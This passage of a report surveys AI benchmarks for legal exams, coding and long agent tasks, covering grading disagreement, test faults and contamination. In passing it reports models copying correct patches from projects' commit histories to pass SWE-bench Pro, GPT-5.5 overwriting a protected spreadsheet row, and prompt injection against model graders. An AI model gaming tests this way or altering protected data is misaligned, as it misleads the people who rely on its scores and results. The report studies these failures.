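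Shin's title overstates his result, because he did not test the written part of the exam. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) tested that part in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*. They gave 21 questions from 2021 to 2023 to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, each with three kinds of prompt, and members of a law faculty graded the 189 answers. The average score was 25.6 out of 100, and in the real exam any score below 25 is an immediate fail. The graders rated 5.3% of the answers good, 9% adequate and none excellent.

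Claude 3 Opus had the best result, averaging 37.1 when the researchers supplied sample answers and the relevant statutes. The statutes reduced complaints about missing or incorrect laws, but did much less to improve the application of law to facts. Graders criticised how the law was applied in 10 of the 36 answers they commented on with statutes, compared with 13 of 36 without any help.

A law graduate then checked every law and precedent cited in the answers and found that about 15% of the references to laws and 67% of those to precedents were false. Higher scores did not mean fewer false references. With the simplest prompt, o3 scored almost twice as high as GPT-4o (29.8 against 16.2), but 35% of its references were false, compared with 12% of GPT-4o's. An answer can therefore score well and still cite invented laws or precedents, which have embarrassed lawyers in court.

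All three models were old by the time this study appeared, so its scores are a poor guide to how newer models would do. Each subject also had a single grader.

### Newer models in Taiwan and Thailand

Taiwan gives future lawyers the same essay questions as future judges and prosecutors, but weights the subjects differently and sets a much higher threshold for judges and prosecutors. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 117 of these questions. Five models reached the lawyers' threshold, which requires placing in the top third of candidates at this stage. The best of them, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, came close to the average score of the people admitted. No model reached the threshold for judges and prosecutors, which admits roughly the top 5 to 10%. The top 3% of candidates beat the best model by more than 100 points out of 800.

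Human examiners had graded the candidates, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the models, so Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether models would outscore law graduates if humans graded both. It is also unclear why the Chinese model Qwen3-235B came first in both exams when the two graders judged only 115 of its points fully correct, compared with 166 for GPT-5.

The Thai evidence is better on this point. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a mock bar exam held early in 2026. Three trained examiners wrote three new questions on partnership and company law. The researchers copied answers from eight models into the same kind of booklet used by 42 people preparing for the bar, then shuffled all the answers together. The examiners did not know that any of the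 candidates were models.

The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30, and the human candidates averaged 12.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best human candidate. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five models scored between 8 and 12. Three of the eight models (38%) and 15 of the 42 human candidates (36%) reached the conventional pass mark of 15. The count of three models comes from the paper's table, but the count in its text is two.

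These averages hide large differences between questions. The first question required distinguishing the rules that govern partners' dealings with each other from the rules on what they owe outsiders. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9 out of 10 on it, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 2, and two other models scored 0. A client with a partnership dispute would have received excellent advice from one leading model and very bad advice from another.

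This is the strongest evidence here that models can write legal essays as well as people who are about to take the bar, because the questions were new and trained examiners graded the answers blind. But the mock exam covered only a small part of the law and was less than a tenth as long as the real Thai exam, which has four sessions of ten questions each. The human candidates were also not yet qualified, and nearly two-thirds of them failed.

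### When models grade the essays

Expert grading is slow and expensive, and researchers increasingly leave it to models. Comparing a model grader with a human one is difficult because human graders disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal essays, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, the reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 means perfect consistency. Averaging the grades of all 17 raised the reliability to 0.96.

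To find out where such disagreement in their Thai exam came from, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had all three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The examiners reached 0.36, while the three models that the researchers studied most closely reached 0.77.

Three answers account for most of the gap. Each reached the right conclusion but did not name the section of the law that decides the matter, and the official grading rules do not cover this omission. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave 1 or 2 points out of 10, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. Most of the models graded close to these two, and none was consistently as strict as the first. On the other 12 answers, examiners and models agreed about equally well (0.73 and 0.79).

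Models may agree with each other because they share one reading of an unclear rule, so high agreement does not show that they grade better than people. The choice of examiner can also decide who passes. It could change the score of a candidate who made this omission by four to seven points, in an exam with a pass mark of 15.

A Polish experiment produced a far larger disagreement. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Unlike a bar exam, it is open only to qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. In the written part, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment and need 50 out of 100 points to pass. The official examiners graded the models' judgments, and the researchers had GPT-4o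 grade the same texts using the official criteria.

| Model | Official examiners | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The examiners failed all three models, while GPT-4o gave them all comfortable passing grades. They disagreed most about the use of legal provisions. The examiners gave every model zero, partly because some of the provisions cited did not exist or did not apply, while GPT-4o gave each model 28 points out of 30. GPT-4o's grades were also so close to the maximum that they barely separated good work from bad (a ceiling effect). The best and worst judgments were 29 points apart in the examiners' grades and 5 points apart in GPT-4o's.

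One likely reason the model graders did so much better in Thailand is that the Thai researchers gave them the official answer to each question. GPT-4o had only general criteria, such as whether a judgment used applicable law, and had to work out which law applied. Nagl found that a rubric written for the specific task does more than anything else to bring a model's grades into line with human ones. GPT-4o was also older than most of the models used in the Thai study.

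The Taiwanese study used official rubrics and two graders, so its results are probably more reliable than GPT-4o's grades in Poland. In support of this method, Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which model grades and expert grades on legal essays correlated at 0.78 to 0.93. But correlation does not measure generosity, because adding 20 points to every essay's grade would leave the correlation unchanged. A few extra points can be enough for a model to pass. Until human examiners grade some of the same essays, it is uncertain how many of the five models really reached the lawyers' threshold.

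Nagl also notes that model graders tend to favour long answers and that candidates can manipulate them through prompt injection. German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible answer wrong because it differs from the sample solution, and Nagl found no study that tests whether model graders follow this rule. He concludes that model graders are ready to give students feedback, score benchmarks and assist examiners, but not to replace examiners when a grade counts.

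### Memory and unseen questions

Contamination could have raised GPT-4's bar score, since Katz and Martínez both used official multiple-choice questions that the publisher had already released and that may have been in the model's training data. Martínez's replication shows that the original score wasn't due to chance, but not that GPT-4 reasoned its way to the answers, because a model that had memorised them would do just as well the second time.

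Chen and colleagues checked for contamination in more than 16,000 Taiwanese multiple-choice questions by comparing models' accuracy across exam years. Models that had memorised old papers should do worse on papers that appeared after their training. Accuracy hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 81.3% on questions from 2020 and 80.1% on questions from 2024. This is weak evidence about Claude, which came out in September 2025, when papers from all five years had probably been public for months. The comparison is more informative for Breeze-7B, a small Taiwanese model from March 2024, which scored 39.8% on both the 2020 and the 2024 papers. This suggests that memorised questions did not raise its score much.

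In the Polish experiment, Karp and colleagues built software that searched laws and past rulings for the models, and used old exam papers to decide how it should work. With this software, GPT-4.1 answered 88.4% of the old multiple-choice questions correctly, but 74% of those in the new exam. Without it, the drop was smaller, from 77.9% to 72%. The researchers had probably fitted their software too closely to the old papers. But the new exam had only 50 questions, and the examiners said its difficulty was different, so chance and harder questions may explain part of the drop.

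A technical limit lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's official score on the new multiple-choice test to 40%. The software could call the model only so often, so the model finished just 30 of the 50 questions in time. It got 20 of those 30 right.

Even on questions it has never seen, a model does not take the exam under the same conditions as a person. Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam with the book open, because its training had stored so much legal text in its parameters. This is a fair objection to comparing its score with a human one, since a person who remembers that much law has usually also learned how to use it. But the comparison with an open book overstates how reliably the model remembers, as the false precedents in the Japanese essays show. In the Polish exam, GPT-4.1 missed 13 of the 50 multiple-choice questions even when it could search the legal provisions,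 although the examiners thought that a person with all the provisions at hand would have got every question right.

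## Automated tests of code writing

Researchers can grade a program by running it, so they rarely need examiners like those who disagreed over the legal essays. They give a model a description of what a program should do, run its answer against a set of unit tests, and count the answer as correct only if it passes every test. The score is therefore only as good as the tests. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, and the tests are these:

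```
second_largest([3, 9, 4])    should return 4
second_largest([-1, -5])     should return -5
second_largest([7, 7, 2])    should return 2
```

A function that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last number passes the first two tests but returns 7 on the third. If the description doesn't explain how to treat repeated numbers, the third test rejects a reasonable answer. If it does but the third test is missing, a faulty function passes. Auditors later found both problems in the benchmarks that companies were using to compare their best models.

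### Counting successes over several attempts

The same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers often sample several answers. A common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If n attempts at a problem include c successes, the standard estimate is:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With 3 successes in 10 samples:

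```
pass@1 = 1 − C(7,1) / C(10,1) = 1 − 7/10    = 0.30
pass@5 = 1 − C(7,5) / C(10,5) = 1 − 21/252  ≈ 0.92
```

A simpler method would take the observed success rate of 0.30 and calculate 1 − 0.7⁵, which gives only 0.83. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this method's estimates are too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 0.75, and researchers sample two answers. They see no success a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two a quarter of the time. The simpler method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625, while the standard estimate gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages the true value of 0.75.

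The same 2021 paper introduced HumanEval, which became the usual test of code writing for several years. According to *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024), it has 164 Python tasks, each with a description in ordinary language and a set of test cases. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collected results for dozens of early models, including these:

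| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-LLaMA-34B | 48.8% | 76.8% | 93.0% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 74.9% | 92.1% |
| Code-LLaMA-Python-13B | 43.3% | 77.4% | 94.1% |
| Codex-300M | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |

With ten attempts per problem, code-davinci-002 solved 74.9% of the problems. It would have solved 99.8% if its 47% single-attempt success rate had applied equally to every problem, but it solved some nearly every time and others almost never. The models' ranking also depends on the number of attempts. Code-LLaMA-Python-13B was the weakest of the three larger models with one attempt and the strongest with ten or a hundred.

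A researcher with the tests can immediately find the successful attempt, but a person who asks for a program and has no tests may not be able to tell which of ten answers works. For that person, pass@1 is the more relevant figure.

HumanEval soon became too easy for leading models. OpenAI reported a score of 67% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when leading models solve nearly all its problems, so that scores can no longer distinguish between them. HumanEval's problems were also public, so later models may have been trained on them.

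### Programming contests

Programming contests offer problems that are harder and new. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from contest sites so that researchers can test models on questions published after the models were trained. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median competitor in simulated contests on the site Codeforces.

Three years later, models attempted the problems from the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which gives university teams of three one computer and five hours. The best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI reported that its system had solved all 12 under the same time limit, and Google reported that a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10. The problems were new, and the contestants could not see the judges' tests, so the systems are unlikely to have relied on memorised answers.

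OpenAI's system used two models to write solutions, and one of them chose which solutions to submit. The result therefore measures the ability to recognise a good solution as well as to write one. It is less informative about ordinary programming, because a contest problem states every requirement and the answer is usually a short program that nobody has to maintain. Programmers at work mostly change large programs that other people wrote, often from an incomplete request.

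### From a reported fault to a test run

*SWE-bench* (2023) brought the tests closer to programmers' work by using 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem is based on an issue (a report of a fault or a request for a change) that the project's programmers have already resolved. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue.

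One of these problems comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checks usernames against a pattern, and the pattern ended with a dollar sign. In Python, a dollar sign matches the end of the text, but it also matches the position just before a final line break. The symbol `\Z` matches only the very end. The project's programmers therefore changed one line in each of two classes:

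```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The line with a minus sign is the old code, and the line with a plus sign replaces it. Programmers call a set of such changes a patch. To solve this problem, a model has to find the right file among the thousands in the project, work out why the pattern allows the line break, and write its own patch.

The harness then applies the model's patch to a copy of the project and runs two sets of tests, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after the fix. For the Django problem, such a test can submit a username ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. The second set passed before the fix and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything those tests cover. The model never sees either set and must pass every test to solve the problem. Its patch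 can differ from the original fix as long as the code behaves as the tests require.

In October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench problems. OpenAI then paid software engineers to review 1,699 of them and released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By February 2026, the best score on this set was 80.9%. Part of the rise comes from the easier, cleaner set and better harnesses, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Models still clearly became far better at this kind of task.

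### What the audits found

Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

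In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires diagrams that show variable types. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the original programmer happened to create, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description from the mathematics library SymPy covers a single fault, but the tests also cover two others that the same patch fixed. The remaining 5.1% had other defects.

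These percentages apply to problems that OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them, and the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But about 82 faulty ones are enough to affect the top scores. A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

A model can still pass a faulty problem if it has seen the answer. OpenAI grew suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One requires a parameter called `edit_only`, though the description does not state this explicitly. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter with that name.

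OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the set, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. The models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of the Django username problem, wrote out the correct patch with its exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another patch word for word.

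This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training, but much weaker evidence of how far this raised their scores, since a model that remembers a patch may also be able to write it without help. GPT-5 could also have leaked hints, because it had the original patches when it asked its questions, although OpenAI used a second model to check for this and reviewed the examples it published by hand. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified* and runs only the 484 problems that work reliably on its own computers.

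OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks from a different set of projects. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. After software agents examined them, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five per task, also reviewed the 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

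A user of the forum LessWrong checked the whole benchmark and reached a similar result. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because the issue or the code is ambiguous or the tests are too narrow. Some tests require the exact class names that the maintainers chose. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also includes tasks whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents.

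The top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is hard to explain by skill alone. If OpenAI's counts are right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score between 66% and 73%. The top model must therefore also have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests probably account for many of these passes, but too few tasks have weak tests as their main fault to account for all of them. In the other cases, the model must have matched requirements that the description left out or got wrong. It may have inferred them from the surrounding code, guessed them or remembered them.

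According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings. The company had found that some models copied correct patches from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes, instead of working out the solutions themselves.

The audits found that overly strict tests hid some of the models' ability, while weak tests, remembered patches and copied solutions overstated it. Neither audit estimates the net effect. The safest conclusion is that models can fix many real faults in established projects, and that a difference of a few points between two recent models on either benchmark means very little.

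### Terminal-Bench and its moving target

Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work. An agent controls a computer by typing commands and has to complete a whole job, such as repairing a broken system or training a model. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task: an instruction, a container (an isolated computing environment), a set of tests and a reference solution. The tests check what the agent has produced, so the agent can use any method that works.

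Top scores on this benchmark are also nearing the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 91.4% on version 2.1, from May 2026. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), from another evaluation company, gives the same model 85.0%. Different harnesses or settings probably account for the gap, which is larger than most differences between leading models on either list.

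The benchmark's developers replaced the tasks with harder ones in July 2026 and revised the new set in August. The same models scored very differently on the three versions:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
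| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

The figures for the first two versions come from the Terminal-Bench team, and those for version 4.0 from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. Snorkel AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers and contributes to the benchmark. These models scored within nine points of each other on version 2.1, but the gap between the best and the worst was nearly 20 points on the harder tasks. The results also show that a score of 80% is a poor guide to performance at the next level of difficulty.

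Fable 5 scored more than ten points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on version 3.0, although the model had not changed. The Terminal-Bench team had given every task a limit of eight hours, so that agents rarely ran out of time, and had fixed 19 tasks with unclear instructions or faulty tests. It had also removed eight tasks: two that had become too easy, two with solutions online, two that provoked refusals, and two with problems the team could not resolve. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the length limit. A refusal lowers a model's score even if the model could have done the task, so the scores can understate how well it would do without its safeguards.

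Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* has the newest results for version 4.0, from late November 2026, based on tests the company ran itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, came first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. A month earlier, Snorkel AI's table had Claude Opus 5.5 first with 64.8% and GPT-6 Astra third with 58.2%. The benchmark's own team pays for its leaderboard runs with grants from several sources, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models it tests.

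Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks with corrected tests. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025), a page that also covers later versions, lists Copilot Fusion first on version 4.1 with 71.2%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 65.8% each.

The order of the leading models is uncertain. With 66 tasks, each task is worth about 1.5 points, so Kimi's lead over GPT-6.2 Astra is two tasks. Snorkel AI gives margins of error of about three points for most leading models, but these reflect only how much a model's score varies when it repeats the same tasks. If the 66 tasks are a sample of all the terminal work people might want done, a score of 65% has a standard error of about six points.

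Terminal-Bench allows agents to use the internet but instructs them not to look up solutions. The team calls this instruction "surprisingly effective", but it is not a technical barrier. Versions 3.0 and later add a stronger protection by running the tests in a separate container, where the agent cannot alter them.

Code can pass a sound set of tests and still be too confusing or badly organised for the project's maintainers to accept. Newer benchmarks are meant to measure this. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis runs on 132 private tasks, grades a change by whether a maintainer would accept it. Senior SWE-bench counts "tasteful" solutions, and the best result Snorkel AI lists is 39.3%, for Claude Opus 5.5. That is about half the top score on SWE-bench Pro, though the two benchmarks also use different tasks.

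### Working code and secure code

Security needs its own tests because a program can do everything its user asked and still be easy to attack. Suppose a model writes a web page for a shop's customers that takes an invoice number and returns the invoice. The page passes every test in which customers request their own invoices. But if it never checks whether the invoice belongs to the person asking for it, anyone can read other customers' invoices by changing the number. An ordinary test suite will usually miss this flaw, and training a model to pass such tests doesn't reward it for adding the check.

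The first studies looked at GitHub Copilot, a tool from 2021 that suggests code while a programmer types. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) gave Copilot 89 programming situations where a well-known security weakness was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable, but the researchers deliberately chose risky situations, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. *Lost at C?* (2022) found that students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one. The difference may have been this small because people reject or correct bad suggestions, or because they write equally insecure code on their own.

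Both studies are dated because they used models far weaker than today's. Neither could show whether models that are better at writing working programs are also better at writing secure ones. Later benchmarks test the same code for both function and security.

*BaxBench* (2025) tests models on 392 tasks in writing backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The researchers first test whether a program works, then attack it. In the original study, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 62% of the tasks. On average across the models, the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

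The gap was much wider in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), which tested agents on 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. About five out of six working solutions were therefore insecure. The researchers had selected requests for which human programmers had originally written vulnerable code, so the results reflect difficult cases more than typical work.

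| Benchmark | Working code | Working and secure code |
|---|---|---|
| *BaxBench* | 62% (best model) | about half of working programs, on average across models |
| *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* | 61% | 10.5% |

These models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports Google's claim that Gemini 4 Carbon is twice as likely to generate secure code as Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had launched two weeks earlier. The claim comes from the model's seller, and the ratio does not give either model's success rate. But if Google means the probability that a piece of code is secure, Argon produced secure code at most half the time on that test, because doubling a higher figure would give more than 100%.

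Insecure code poses a different hazard from skill at attacking other systems, because it can cause harm even when the user is not hostile and the model does only what the user wanted. A developer who sees that a new feature works may publish it with a security weakness still in it. How often this leads to harm depends on how carefully people review the code and whether attackers find the weakness, and none of these benchmarks measures either.

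### Large projects and developers' own reports

Companies also cite the share of their code that models write. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. By 2026, Amodei was claiming that models wrote most of the code at major AI companies. These figures are good evidence that professional programmers use the tools heavily on real work, including work that no benchmark covers.

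The share of code written by models is a poor measure of how much work they have taken over. A company can count lines, characters or accepted suggestions, and each gives a different share. The share also rises if a model writes longer code for the same job. If programmers write 100 lines of a project and a model writes 300, the model's share is 75%. If the model had needed 900 lines to do the same job, its share would be 90%, although it had done no more useful work. The share also doesn't show whether programmers finish sooner, which can only be determined by comparing them with people working without the tools.

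A single large project can reveal things that the share of test tasks solved cannot. A prominent example is the port of Bun, an open-source program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. A port rewrites a program in another language while keeping its behaviour the same. Porting Bun is a much larger task than fixing one fault in SWE-bench, because all the parts of the new program have to work together.

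Porting a program is also a favourable task for a model. The old program defines almost everything the new one should do, and its tests can check much of the result. A team that starts a new product has to decide what to build and has no earlier version to compare it with. Success with a port is therefore weak evidence that a model could design a program of the same size.

A developer's own report on such a project can show that the work was possible at least once. When the code is public, as Bun's is, other programmers can check some of the report by reading the code and running the tests. They usually can't check how many hours people spent on instructions and corrections, how many attempts failed, or how long the work would have taken without a model. Developers are also more likely to write about a success than about a project they abandoned. Bun's case also involves a commercial interest,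 since Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company behind Bun.

Passing the old tests would also not show that the port had gained the memory safety people usually want from Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, which are a common source of security weaknesses. But programmers can mark sections of code as "unsafe", and the compiler then allows operations there that it cannot check. A port that relies heavily on such sections can behave exactly like the original and gain much less protection. Outsiders can count these sections in the public code and, over a longer period, compare crashes and security fixes in the Rust and Zig versions.

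## Tests of agents on long tasks with tools

Unit tests suit tasks that produce a program, but office tasks often produce something else, such as a corrected order, an expense claim or a memo. An agent may need hundreds of steps in several applications to complete one. To test agents on these tasks, researchers build a simulated workplace, give the agent a request and a set of tools, and then examine what it produced or changed.

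### A shop with a simulated customer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in two simulated workplaces, an online shop and an airline's booking desk. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent can't see.

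In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so only one result is right. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if the database shows the return of the bottle and no other change, and if its messages to Mei include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

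This check is fast and needs no human judge, but it works only if the customer's instructions lead to a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and looked for faulty instructions in the tasks it rarely solved. Even so, four of the 40 failed GPT-4o runs they later read were still due to errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. The check can also pass an agent that breaks the shop's policy. For example, if the agent records Mei's return without asking her to confirm it, as the policy requires, the database looks the same as if she had agreed.

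GPT-4o had the best results in 2024, completing 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. When the researchers removed the written policy, its score fell by 4.4 points in the shop and by 22.4 in the airline, where the baggage allowance depends on the passenger's membership and cabin. GPT-4o had apparently handled much of the shop's work by common sense rather than by the rules.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer also has tools, as in technical support, so the agent has to deal with changes the customer makes.

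### One success or an unbroken run

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of consistency, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. It is the counterpart of pass@k, the probability that at least one does. If n runs of a task include c successes, the estimate is the number of ways to pick k successful runs, divided by the number of ways to pick any k runs. With 7 successes in 10 runs:

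```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^1 = C(7,1) / C(10,1) = 7/10    = 0.70
pass^4 = C(7,4) / C(10,4) = 35/210  ≈ 0.17

pass@4 = 1 − C(3,4) / C(10,4) = 1 − 0/210 = 1.00
```

The same ten runs give an estimate of 17% for four successes in a row and 100% for at least one success in four. Only three runs failed, so any four of the ten include a success. Raising the success rate of 0.70 to the fourth power gives 0.24, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average, and a similar shortcut underestimates pass@k. A benchmark's overall pass^k is the average across its tasks.

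When an agent has to succeed every time, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A customer who asks for a refund wants the right amount on the right card, and the shop can't run the request four times and keep the best result. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is enough for users who can retry, provided that they can recognise a success, as a programmer with good tests can, and that failures do little harm.

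In the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded more than 60% of the time on a single run, but less than 25% of the time on all of eight runs in a row. That is a poor result for a business, though the figure would have been only about 2% if GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every task. It must have handled some requests correctly almost every time and others rarely. A shop that knew which requests the agent handled reliably could give it those and leave the rest to its staff.

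Pass^k is limited because it measures repeated attempts at the same task. GPT-4o would complete four different shop tasks, picked at random, only about 14% of the time (0.61⁴). *CAST* (2026) still reports pass^k for τ-bench, but many benchmarks of longer tasks run each task once per model because of the cost. Their scores estimate pass^1 and can't show whether the model would succeed again on the same task.

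### A desktop with 31 websites

The original OSWorld tests agents on a computer desktop, with tasks that take a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a version called OSWorld-Verified. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The developers built copies of 31 websites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so that every run starts from the same state and they can inspect the final state.

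One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guidelines, match receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier claim. A new email can arrive while it is working and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another model that knows only certain facts about the task.

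When the agent finishes, the harness checks the final state against a list of requirements, averaging about 27 per task. The agent can meet them in any order. Most checks are ordinary code. Models grade the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and these checks account for about 12% of the total score. Two people completed each task to confirm that it was possible.

*RSIAgent* (2026) defines the benchmark's two main scores. Each task has a score between 0 and 1. Partial credit is the average of these scores, and binary completion is the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1. An agent that scores 0.9 on every task has 90% partial credit and 0% binary completion, while an agent that scores 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest has 50% on both.

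In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest binary completion rate, at 20.6%, with partial credit of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 came close on partial credit (49.5%) but completed only 13% of the tasks, at about a third of the cost. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported 21.2% binary completion and 53.3% partial credit for its developers' largest model. The 72.6% reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is partial credit, so it is comparable with Claude Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Comparing it with the 20.6% would greatly overstate how fast agents improved. Scores can also cover different tasks. *RSIAgent* uses only the 82 tasks that run offline, and counts one of them as zero because its setup failed.

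The agents usually failed because they lost track of what they were supposed to be doing, and seldom because they could not click or write code. In a task about purchase orders, chat messages change the budget and the approved suppliers while the agent is working. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row, while Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet but missed an approval. None of the models the developers analysed spent more than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

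Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the agents, meaning that their average partial credit was below 0.3. One obstacle was a pop-up advertisement that kept moving. A person can easily close it, but an agent that works from screenshots clicks where the button used to be.

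### Legal research with checked sources

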